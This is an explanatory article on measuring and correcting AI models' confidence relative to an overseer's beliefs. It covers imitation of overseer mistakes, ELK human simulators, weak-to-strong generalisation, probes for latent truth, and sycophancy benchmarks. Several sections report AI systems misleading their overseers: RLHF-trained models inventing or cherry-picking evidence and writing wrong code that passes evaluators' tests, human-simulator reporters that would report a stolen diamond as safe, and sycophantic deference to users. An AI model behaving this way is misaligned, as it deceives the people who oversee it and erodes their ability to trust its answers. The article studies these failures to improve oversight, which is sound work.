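The harm depends on the kind of mistakes the overseer makes. If the overseer mislabels a random 20% of questions whose answers are clear from the input, a perfect imitator gives the right answer every time but states only 80% confidence. It is underconfident by 20 points whether it agrees or disagrees with the overseer. If the overseer instead gets one recognisable kind of question wrong every time, the imitator gives the same wrong answers with almost 100% confidence.

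A perfect imitator therefore contradicts the overseer only when the overseer gives an answer other than their usual one. When it states 90% confidence, the overseer gives the other answer 10% of the time, so its contradiction rate equals 1 minus its average confidence. An evaluator can check this without knowing the correct answers. The model in the thousand-question example had 80% confidence and contradicted its overseer on 30% of questions, while a perfect imitator would have done so on 20%. A contradiction rate that matched would be only weak evidence of imitation, because a model calibrated to the truth would also match if its overseer were always right. A model's accuracy can exceed its overseer's by no more than its contradiction rate, so a perfect imitator with 95% average confidence can be at most five percentage points more accurate than its overseer.

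### Human simulators and direct translators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes two things that a model could learn from human labels. In its example, an AI guards a diamond. The AI's predictor forecasts what a security camera will show, and its reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on their own answers.

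A direct translator puts the predictor's representation of what happened into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief steals the diamond and fakes the camera image, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. In the notation used here, the direct translator estimates P(Y | X) and the human simulator estimates P(H | X).

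Christiano and colleagues point out that if people make even rare labelling mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower training loss than the direct translator because it reproduces them. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and make 100 mistakes, all predictable from the input. A direct translator that is 99% confident in the truth has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.001 for a human simulator that is 99.9% confident in what people will say.

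If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on the training data, so the labels can't distinguish between them. Labels could be free of mistakes if people label only simple cases that they fully understand. The reporters' answers would then differ later, on cases too complicated for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. They did not claim to know which reporter training would find. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

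### Shared misconceptions

A test of conditional calibration can fail to detect a human simulator. Suppose a model trained on an overseer's labels answers 1,000 yes/no questions and always gives the overseer's answer. Its developer has checked some earlier answers and set its confidence to 90%. The model gets 50 questions wrong because it has learned a misconception of the overseer's from the labels. Of the other 950 answers, 900 are right. Half of all the answers are "yes" and half are "no", with the mistakes split evenly between them.

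| Group | Cases | Share right | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Overseer believed "yes" | 500 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Overseer believed "no" | 500 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Shared misconceptions | 50 | 0% | 90% | −90 points |
| Other questions | 950 | 94.7% | 90% | +4.7 points |

The model passes the calibration test both overall and conditional on the overseer's belief. Like the model that only repeats its overseer, it never contradicts the overseer, so there are no contradictions to test. Recording the overseer's confidence would not help either if the overseer is as sure of the misconceptions as of everything else.

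Grouping the questions by subject might expose the problem. If all 50 misconceptions belong to one subject with 100 questions, and the model is right on 47 of the other 50, its accuracy in that subject is 47% and the gap is 43 points. If the misconceptions are spread evenly over ten subjects of 100 questions each, the model can be right on 90% of the questions in every subject, and the gap disappears again. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of where the misconceptions lie, such as a list of popular medical myths. The list must not come from the test results, because that would select cases by their outcome.

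Another option is to condition on the belief of someone who doesn't hold the misconceptions. Suppose an outside expert answers those 50 questions correctly and is right on 90% of the others, independently of the model. The expert's overall accuracy is 90.5%, about the same as the model's. The model contradicts the expert on 185 questions and is right on 90 of them (49%), so it is overconfident by 41 points on these questions. That gap alone doesn't reveal a misconception, because any model this confident would be overconfident when it contradicts an equally accurate expert whose errors are independent of its own. But 50 of the 95 contradictions that the model gets wrong come from the misconceptions, so someone who reads them has a good chance of noticing the pattern. A second overseer with the same training as the first would probably have agreed with the model on all 50.

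### Weak supervisors and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on how far models copy their overseers' mistakes, with a small language model in place of the human overseer. The OpenAI researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

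They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model (the student) recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it. On the language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but on the chatbot comparisons, students usually recovered only about 10%.

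Students still copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, the student agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right, so some of their agreements must have been shared errors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the chatbot comparisons often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors.

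Burns and colleagues also split agreement by whether the supervisor was right. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn them. These agreement rates don't measure calibration, because they condition on whether the supervisor was right, but together with the supervisor's accuracy they determine how often the student is right when it contradicts the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and a student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student then contradicts the supervisor 190 times and is right in 120 of those cases (63%). If the student agreed with only 40% of the wrong answers, it would contradict the supervisor 250 times and be right in 180 of those cases (72%).

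To reduce copying, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. The student's training target became

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"),

where α rose during the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this increased the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors and confidently contradicted it more often. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and it made some benchmarks worse.

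Burns and colleagues found a gain in accuracy but didn't test whether the students were calibrated. The formula gives a reason to doubt that they were. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student answers "yes". With α at 0.75, the student's target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, and with α at 0.5 it is 65%. The target doesn't depend on whether the student began at 55% or 95%, or on how often the student is right when it contradicts the supervisor. A loss like this can therefore teach a student to contradict its supervisor confidently without teaching it to match its confidence to its accuracy.

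The results also depended on how easily the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could imitate it perfectly, the student barely improved on it. When the supervisor's labels were equally accurate but had random errors, the student was much more accurate than the labels. On the language benchmarks, students recovered almost none of the gap when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

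Burns and colleagues warned that future models may find human mistakes easy to imitate because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The students in their experiment had no comparable exposure to the mistakes of the small model that supervised them, which limits what the experiment implies about human overseers. Larger students copied fewer of the small model's errors, but larger models may copy more errors when the overseer is a person.

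### How much miscalibration a student inherits

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to bound the student's calibration error using that of its teacher, the weak supervisor. They used marginal calibration error. For each possible answer, this takes the average gap between the probability a model gives that answer and how often the answer is right when the model gives it that probability, and it then adds up the gaps for all answers. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the ECE on yes/no questions. Their bound is

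|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−D)),

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. If the student imitates the teacher closely, D is small and, according to the bound, their calibration errors must be similar. Yao and colleagues therefore advised against combining a badly calibrated teacher with a student that overfits to it.

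The bound is loose even for close imitation. At a divergence of 0.05, it allows the calibration error to change by 2√(1 − e^(−0.05)) = 0.44, or 0.22 in terms of ECE. A teacher that always predicts 80% and a student that always predicts 66% have a divergence of about 0.05, but this 14-point difference can change the calibration error by at most 0.28.

A more serious problem is that the bound is false as stated. Calibration depends on how often "yes" is right among cases with the same stated probability, but the proof uses how often it is right among cases with the same input. Suppose the answer to half the questions is "yes" and a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. A student gives "yes" 51% on every question where "yes" is right and 49% on every question where it is wrong. The divergence is only 0.0002, so the bound allows a change of 0.03.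 But the student's calibration error is 0.98, because "yes" is always right when it says 51% and always wrong when it says 49%.

The argument does work for a different quantity, a model's average distance from the true probabilities P(Y | X), added up over the possible answers. Calibration error is never larger than this distance, so a weaker result survives:

student's calibration error ≤ teacher's distance from the true probabilities + 2√(1 − e^(−D)).

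In the example, the teacher's distance is 1, so the student's error can be up to 1.03. So a teacher can be perfectly calibrated and still guarantee very little about its student.

Neither version of the bound rules out contradictions between teacher and student, because both average over all questions. If a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 80% and its student gives it 20%, the divergence on that question is 0.83. An average divergence of 0.05 therefore allows such contradictions on up to 6% of questions. Even if the student were wrong on all of them, they would add at most 0.10 to its calibration error, far less than the 0.44 that the bound permits.

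Yao and colleagues also trained students from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, to predict which of two replies people considered less harmful. The larger students tended to have higher ECE. Training them for longer on the teacher's predictions lowered both their ECE and their accuracy, bringing them closer to the teacher on both measures. The largest GPT-2 model even became less accurate than its teacher, the smallest GPT-2 model. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have preferred the students that had copied more, although copying also removes the disagreements that could correct the teacher's errors.

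### Truth in the activations

A model whose outputs follow a flawed overseer may still represent the truth internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models on labels that were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, a sum was labeled true only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of 12 datasets and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters.

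They then trained linear probes on the models' activations (their internal states) for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe that had learned Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 on average, and one that had learned the correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best kind of probe scored 0.79 without seeing any of Bob's prompts, which recovers about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the difference.

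Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues could also detect when a model had switched to Bob's rule, without any examples of it, by recording how the probes normally behaved on Alice's easy questions and flagging unusual patterns. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

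In the example of shared misconceptions, a probe like this might identify the 50 wrong answers even though the model's answers never contradict its overseer. But the quirky models were trained partly on Alice's correct labels, so they had to represent the truth to answer her questions. Training only on one overseer's flawed labels doesn't require this, and if the model's earlier training text contained the same misconception, its activations may not represent the truth at all.

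The results also depended on the training method and the prompts. Updating all of a model's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, reduced the share recovered by the best kind of probe from 76% to 69%. For one model, varying the wording of the questions reduced the average share recovered across all probing methods from 63% to 41%. AUROC measures only ranking, so an evaluator would still have to calibrate a probe's scores before using them as probabilities.

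### Training on approval

Many chatbots learn from human approval as well as from labelled answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Training on labels teaches a model to reproduce the overseer's mistakes at the rate they occur. RLHF can do worse, because it favours the outputs most likely to win approval. If people approve a plainly explained correct answer 60% of the time and a persuasively explained wrong one 70%, the wrong answer earns more reward.

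Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human evaluators. Models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers in one task, and wrote programs in the other. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgments of answers to the same kind of question. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

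| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Accuracy did not improve much in any of the three settings. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The evaluators' feedback indicated that the trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write less readable programs that were wrong but passed the evaluators' own tests.

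Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that major bugs in the training code may explain much of the effect. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to 482 before giving them to the model, which usually removed the information needed to answer. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right, and being correct did little to increase the model's reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter.

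They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose significantly with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

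Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. On the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, so the bugs may explain less of the result there. The original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source. On that reading, the experiment shows what can happen when approval comes from an overseer who can't see the evidence, but it is weak evidence that RLHF has the same effect when the overseer can see it.

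Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on their users' feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a textbook on the method, gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model responded with admiration.

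Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with probes. The method they used had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but it did no better than chance on models trained with RLHF. Probes had given more encouraging results on the quirky models, but those models had learned to follow a known wrong rule on questions they could also answer correctly. If a model trained on shortened stories never knew the right answer, a probe could not have found it.

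None of these experiments measured conditional calibration. Wen and colleagues' evaluators stated their confidence only after reading the model's argument, so the data don't record what they believed beforehand. With the task-specific reward, evaluators rejected 59 of every 100 wrong answers before RLHF but only 35 afterwards. If their approval were used as the overseer's belief, the 24 additional wrong answers they accepted would count as agreements instead of contradictions. The model would then look more reliable when contradicting its overseer because it had become better at persuading people of wrong answers.

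## Models that are told what the overseer believes

A user who writes "I think the answer is no" beside a question puts the overseer's belief in the model's input, whereas a model trained on an overseer's labels learns to predict such beliefs. The ideal predictor uses everything in its input, so it is calibrated given any belief that the prompt states. If a model's confidence and accuracy differ for a stated belief, the model has given that belief too much or too little weight, and the overseer's private information can no longer explain the difference.

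### How far confidence should move

Suppose a model thinks its answer to a yes/no question has a probability p of being right, and then learns that a user disagrees. The user is right with probability u. If the model's answer is right, the user must be wrong, which has probability 1 − u. If the model's answer is wrong, the user must be right, which has probability u. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives

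P(model's answer is right | user disagrees) = p(1 − u) ÷ [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)u].

If a model is 80% confident in an answer and a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. If the same user agrees, it should rise to (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 86%.

The rule is simpler in log-odds, log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. Agreement adds the user's log-odds, log[u ÷ (1 − u)], to the model's, and disagreement subtracts them. A user who is right half the time should therefore not change the model's confidence, and the model should switch to the user's answer only if u is greater than p.

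Sycophancy, in these terms, means giving a user's view more weight than it deserves as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy in much the same way. They add that whether a change of answer was warranted depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. If the 80% model's confidence falls to 40%, its log-odds have moved 4.4 times as far as they should, a change that would be warranted if the user were right 86% of the time.

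The next table compares three responses on 1,000 questions. The user agrees with the model's original answer on 560, and that answer is right on 480 of them. The user disagrees on the other 440, and the original answer is right on 320 of those.

| Response to the user's view | Confidence in original answer if user agrees (85.7% right) | Confidence in original answer if user disagrees (72.7% right) |
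|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 80% |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Treats the user as right 86% of the time | 96% | 40% |

The final answer of the model in the last row always matches the user's. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, while its average confidence in its final answers stays at 80%. Because these answers never contradict the user, the evaluator should identify contradictions by comparing the user's answer with the one the model gives when it isn't shown the user's view.

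When a question has more than two options, a user's disagreement should count for more, because a mistaken user is less likely to pick any particular wrong answer. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer to a four-option question and splits the rest evenly among the other three, and the user's mistakes are also evenly spread. If a user who is right 60% of the time picks a different answer, the model's confidence should fall to 65%.

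### When errors are related

The formula assumes that the user is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong. Shared misconceptions break this assumption. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions, and the user is right on 70% of the questions the model gets right but only 20% of those it gets wrong. The user's overall accuracy is still 60%, but the model is now right 86% of the time when they disagree and 78% of the time when they agree. The model should therefore become more confident when this user disagrees and less confident when this user agrees.

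The opposite happens if the user knows most about the questions that are hard for the model. A user who is right on 55% of the questions the model gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong is also 60% accurate overall. Disagreement from this user should lower the model's confidence to 69%.

If the overseer's view is based only on evidence the model has already used, it should not change the model's confidence, and neither should a repeated objection. A model that treated the same objection as new evidence each time would lower its confidence from 80% to 73% and then to 64%.

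### Matched prompts

To measure how far an overseer's view moves a model, an evaluator asks the same question in three separate conversations: one that states no view, one that states a correct view and one that states a wrong view. The evaluator records the model's answer and confidence in each, along with the correct answer. The model's confidence when given no view is p, and comparing the other two conversations with it shows the effect of each view.

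Every question appears in two versions, one where the simulated user holds the correct view and one where the user holds a wrong view, so the user's errors are unrelated to the model's. The evaluator can simulate a user of any accuracy by weighting the results. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the evaluator gives the correct-view versions a weight of 0.6 and the wrong-view versions 0.4. If the prompt states the user's accuracy, the weights must match it, or a model that relies on the stated accuracy will look miscalibrated.

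In many tests of sycophancy, the overseer's stated view is always wrong. These tests can measure how often a model gives up a right answer, but not whether its confidence is calibrated given the overseer's view, because they leave out cases where the overseer is right.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows why both correct and incorrect user views matter. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly (59.5%). Its accuracy rose to 83% when the user stated the correct answer and fell to 21.5% when the user stated a plausible wrong answer. If the user is right 60% of the time, these results average to 58.4%, slightly worse than if the user had offered no view. The user would have to be right more than about 62% of the time for their views to improve the model's accuracy.

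If the overseer's view comes in a follow-up message, the evaluator also needs a follow-up that expresses no view, because a second turn alone can change answers and confidence. In Tran's experiment, asking again made the model abandon five of its 119 right answers and correct none of its 81 wrong ones. An objection that offered no alternative made it abandon 71 and correct 12, so most of that change came from the objection rather than the extra turn. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about three points of confidence over five turns of neutral requests to elaborate, although the test used only 15 questions.

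Reading a model's explanation cannot replace matched prompts as a test of whether a user's suggestion influenced the model. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) found that only 1.5% of the explanations they examined mentioned such influence.

### An early test and a correction

Sicilia and colleagues were the first to study how sycophancy affects estimates of a model's uncertainty. They had open models of the time answer 3,900 exam and reasoning questions and predict the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations. The prompts contained no suggestion from the simulated user, a correct one, or a randomly chosen wrong one. Some simulated users also claimed to be 20% or 80% sure.

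When predicting conversations, four models lost 21 to 45 percentage points of accuracy if every user suggestion was wrong and gained 18 to 42 if every suggestion was right. Users who claimed to be only 20% sure still lowered accuracy by 17 to 48 points when they were wrong. On a yes/no question, a user who is 20% sure of "yes" thinks "no" is more likely, so a model that took the figure literally would have moved away from the suggestion.

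Suggestions also improved the Brier score of the models' confidence in most settings, especially when the suggestions were all right or all wrong. This is probably because the researchers refitted the conversion from raw confidence to probability for each mix of suggestions. If every suggestion is wrong and the model usually follows it, the model is nearly always wrong, and a constant low confidence scores well. Stating 10% on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.09 if 10% are right, which is better than the 0.25 from stating 50% when half are right, but neither constant helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

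Their correction, SyRoUP, extends Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from a model's raw confidence score Z to the probability that its answer is right:

log-odds of being right = (α + α_k) × Z + (β + β_k).

Here k is the type of suggestion (none, or one with unstated, low or high confidence), so each type gets its own slope and intercept. The researchers evaluated the adjusted confidence by how much of the variation in correctness it explained. For confidence based on token probabilities, this share rose from −0.6% with ordinary Platt scaling to 5.0% with this method when users' stated confidence matched their accuracy. When it did not match, the share rose only from −0.1% to 0.2%.

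Even the larger figure is small, and SyRoUP leaves out the distinction that matters most here, which is whether the model's answer agrees with the user's suggestion. Its types describe only how the user made the suggestion, so two answers with the same raw score and suggestion type get the same adjusted confidence, even if one repeats the user's answer and the other contradicts it.

### Does the move match the source's accuracy?

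Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared a model's confidence with what Bayes' rule would give. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how often that model was right. They invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They measured confidence from Gemma's token probabilities, which they first adjusted to be roughly calibrated.

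In some versions, the prompt hid the model's own first answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the model's final confidence in that answer was above or below what Bayes' rule prescribed.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the model's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, the model usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its own initial confidence was above 77%. For advisers with stated accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 92% and 96%, instead of the 60% and 70% given by Bayes' rule.

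Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect, making the model more confident without any new evidence. This increase disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. In an ordinary conversation the first answer is visible, so the two errors partly cancel. The model ended up 8.6 points too confident after opposing advice, even though it still gave that advice about twice its proper weight. An evaluator who tested only ordinary conversations would conclude that the model defers slightly too little, but it might defer far too much if the same disagreement arrived before it had answered.

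Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this pattern, since a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement. But part of the asymmetry may come from measuring changes in confidence in probability, which has a ceiling, rather than in log-odds, which don't. If a model is 90% confident and an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with it, its confidence should rise by 7.3 points and can't rise by more than 10, so it can't overreact by a factor of more than 1.4. If the adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall by 20.8 points but could fall by 90.

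The benchmark also assumes that the adviser's stated accuracy is correct. The experimental condition determined the adviser's answer, regardless of the truth. The experiment therefore shows whether the model used the stated figure consistently, but not whether its final confidence matched how often it was right.

Other studies disagree on how much a source's reliability affects models' answers. *When Truth Is Overridden* reports that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and that describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4% for any model. Shapira and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, and gave them the source's past accuracy as a percentage. The higher the percentage, the more often the models adopted the source's wrong answer. When a user and an apparently reliable source backed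 different wrong answers, models that changed their answers followed the source more often than the user.

The newer models did not seem to defer mainly to win approval. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect whether the prompt told the model that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. However, models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

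Making a model less deferential can also make it worse at accepting corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. In half of these cases, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Prompts that warned models about deferring to users also made them less responsive to credible sources. These rates can't show which model was closer to Bayes' rule, because a low adoption rate may result from either giving the suggestion too little weight or having high initial confidence. For example, a model that is 95% sure should keep its answer when a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees.

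### What counts as no sycophancy

Few real prompts state how often the user is right, so researchers need another way to decide how much deference is appropriate. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares how far a model's log-odds move when an opinion is attributed to the user with how far they move when the same opinion is attributed to a third party. It treats the extra movement for the user as sycophancy, which can be measured without knowing the correct answer.

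| Model | Move for a third party | Additional move for the user | Total | User accuracy that would justify the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 | 76% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the total, assuming independent errors. By the researchers' measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini are about equally sycophantic, although GPT-4o-mini moved more than twice as far in total. A model that gives everyone's opinion too much weight would pass this test, and Gemma's response to its fictitious adviser shows that models can overvalue advice that doesn't come from the user.

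In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) instead used questions on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. They wrote over 11,000 prompts about 349 claims, varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim, and screened out prompts that contained new evidence. Other language models estimated what probability each reply expressed for the claim. The Pander Score is the slope of the model's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the model's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's.

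| Model | Score when the user asks about the claim | Score when the user assigns a task based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Zero is the right score only if the user's belief adds nothing to what the model knows. If a user's confidence were calibrated and based on independent evidence, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule would add the user's full log-odds to the model's, and the right score would be 100. A low score therefore supports trust in a model that answers questions about public facts, but is little evidence of how the model would weigh the opinion of a doctor who has examined the patient. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model too rigid to respond to new evidence could also score well.

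### Training a model to agree

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages calibration. The training rewarded the open model Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language, and penalized it for contradicting those answers. On 1,000 exam questions, the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the results do not establish the collapse described in the title.

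These results don't rule out harm to conditional calibration either. The exam questions did not include a user's view, so Sahoo could not break the results down by whether the user was right. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. A stronger test would give matched prompts to the original and trained models.

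### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, while Atwell and colleagues asked models to state it in words. These measures can differ substantially. In one experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the method of comparison can affect which measure looks better calibrated, even when the answers are identical.

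Pressure from a user can worsen the calibration of both token probabilities and stated confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers. Expected calibration error rose from 6% to 26% for token probabilities and from 22% to 42% for stated confidence. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence based on token probabilities increased, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

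Tran found that the measures can also move in opposite directions. After users argued for wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE rose from 0.230 to 0.411 for token probabilities but fell from 0.497 to 0.375 for stated confidence. Despite the lower ECE, the model became slightly more underconfident on average, as its stated confidence fell from 28% to 10% while its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. A third measure, the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, hardly changed, with an ECE of 0.220 before the argument and 0.203 after.

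An evaluator should test the kind of confidence that the overseer will see. If an application displays the model's stated confidence, a good result for token probabilities doesn't show that the displayed figure is reliable when the user disagrees. When both measures are available, recording them on the same matched prompts shows whether an apparent change in deference depends on the measure used.

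## Recalibrating confidence by overseer belief

A developer who has measured the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy for each overseer belief can correct the confidence without retraining the model. The correction maps the model's stated confidence and the overseer's belief to a new confidence. The developer fits it on a calibration set of past cases, each with the model's confidence, the belief the overseer stated beforehand, and the truth.

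### Separate bins for each belief

Histogram binning replaces a model's confidence with the share of right answers among similar past cases. To correct for the overseer's belief, the developer runs it once for each belief:

1. Divide the calibration set by the overseer's belief.
2. Within each belief, sort the cases into bins by the model's confidence.
3. Calculate the share of right answers in each bin.
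4. For a new case, find the bin that matches its belief and confidence, and state that bin's share.

In the thousand-question example, recalibration would change the model's confidence from 80% on every answer to 88.6% when it agrees with the overseer and 60% when it contradicts them, which lowers its Brier score from 0.160 to 0.143. Platt scaling and other methods that don't use the overseer's belief would leave confidence at 80% on every answer, because 80% already matches the model's average accuracy.

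Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, used separate binning for groups of similar questions and answers, and their guarantee applies equally to groups defined by belief. With probability at least 1 − α, the corrected confidence in every bin of every group is within ε of the true share of right answers, where

ε = √[ln(2N ÷ (bα)) ÷ (2(b − 1))] + ν.

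Here N is the number of calibration cases, b is the smallest number in any bin, and ν is the most by which errors in the truth labels can shift the share of right answers. With 1,000 cases, at least 300 in each bin and perfect labels, ε is 9 points at 95% probability. This figure is cautious because it must hold for any data and for all bins at once; by comparison, the standard error on 300 contradictions is 2.8 points. If label errors can shift the share by 10 points, ε rises to 19 points, and collecting more cases with the same kind of labels cannot bring it below 10.

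Binning can worsen the Brier score when a cell is small, because the share of right answers in a few cases is a noisy estimate of the model's true accuracy. If the true accuracy in a cell is q and the cell has n calibration cases, the estimate has an average squared error of q(1 − q) ÷ n. The correction improves the expected Brier score only if the squared gap between the model's confidence and its true accuracy is larger than that error. With 30 contradictions and a true accuracy of 60%, the gap has to exceed about 9 points. At a true accuracy of 75%, correcting a five-point gap improves the expected score only if the cell has more than 75 cases.

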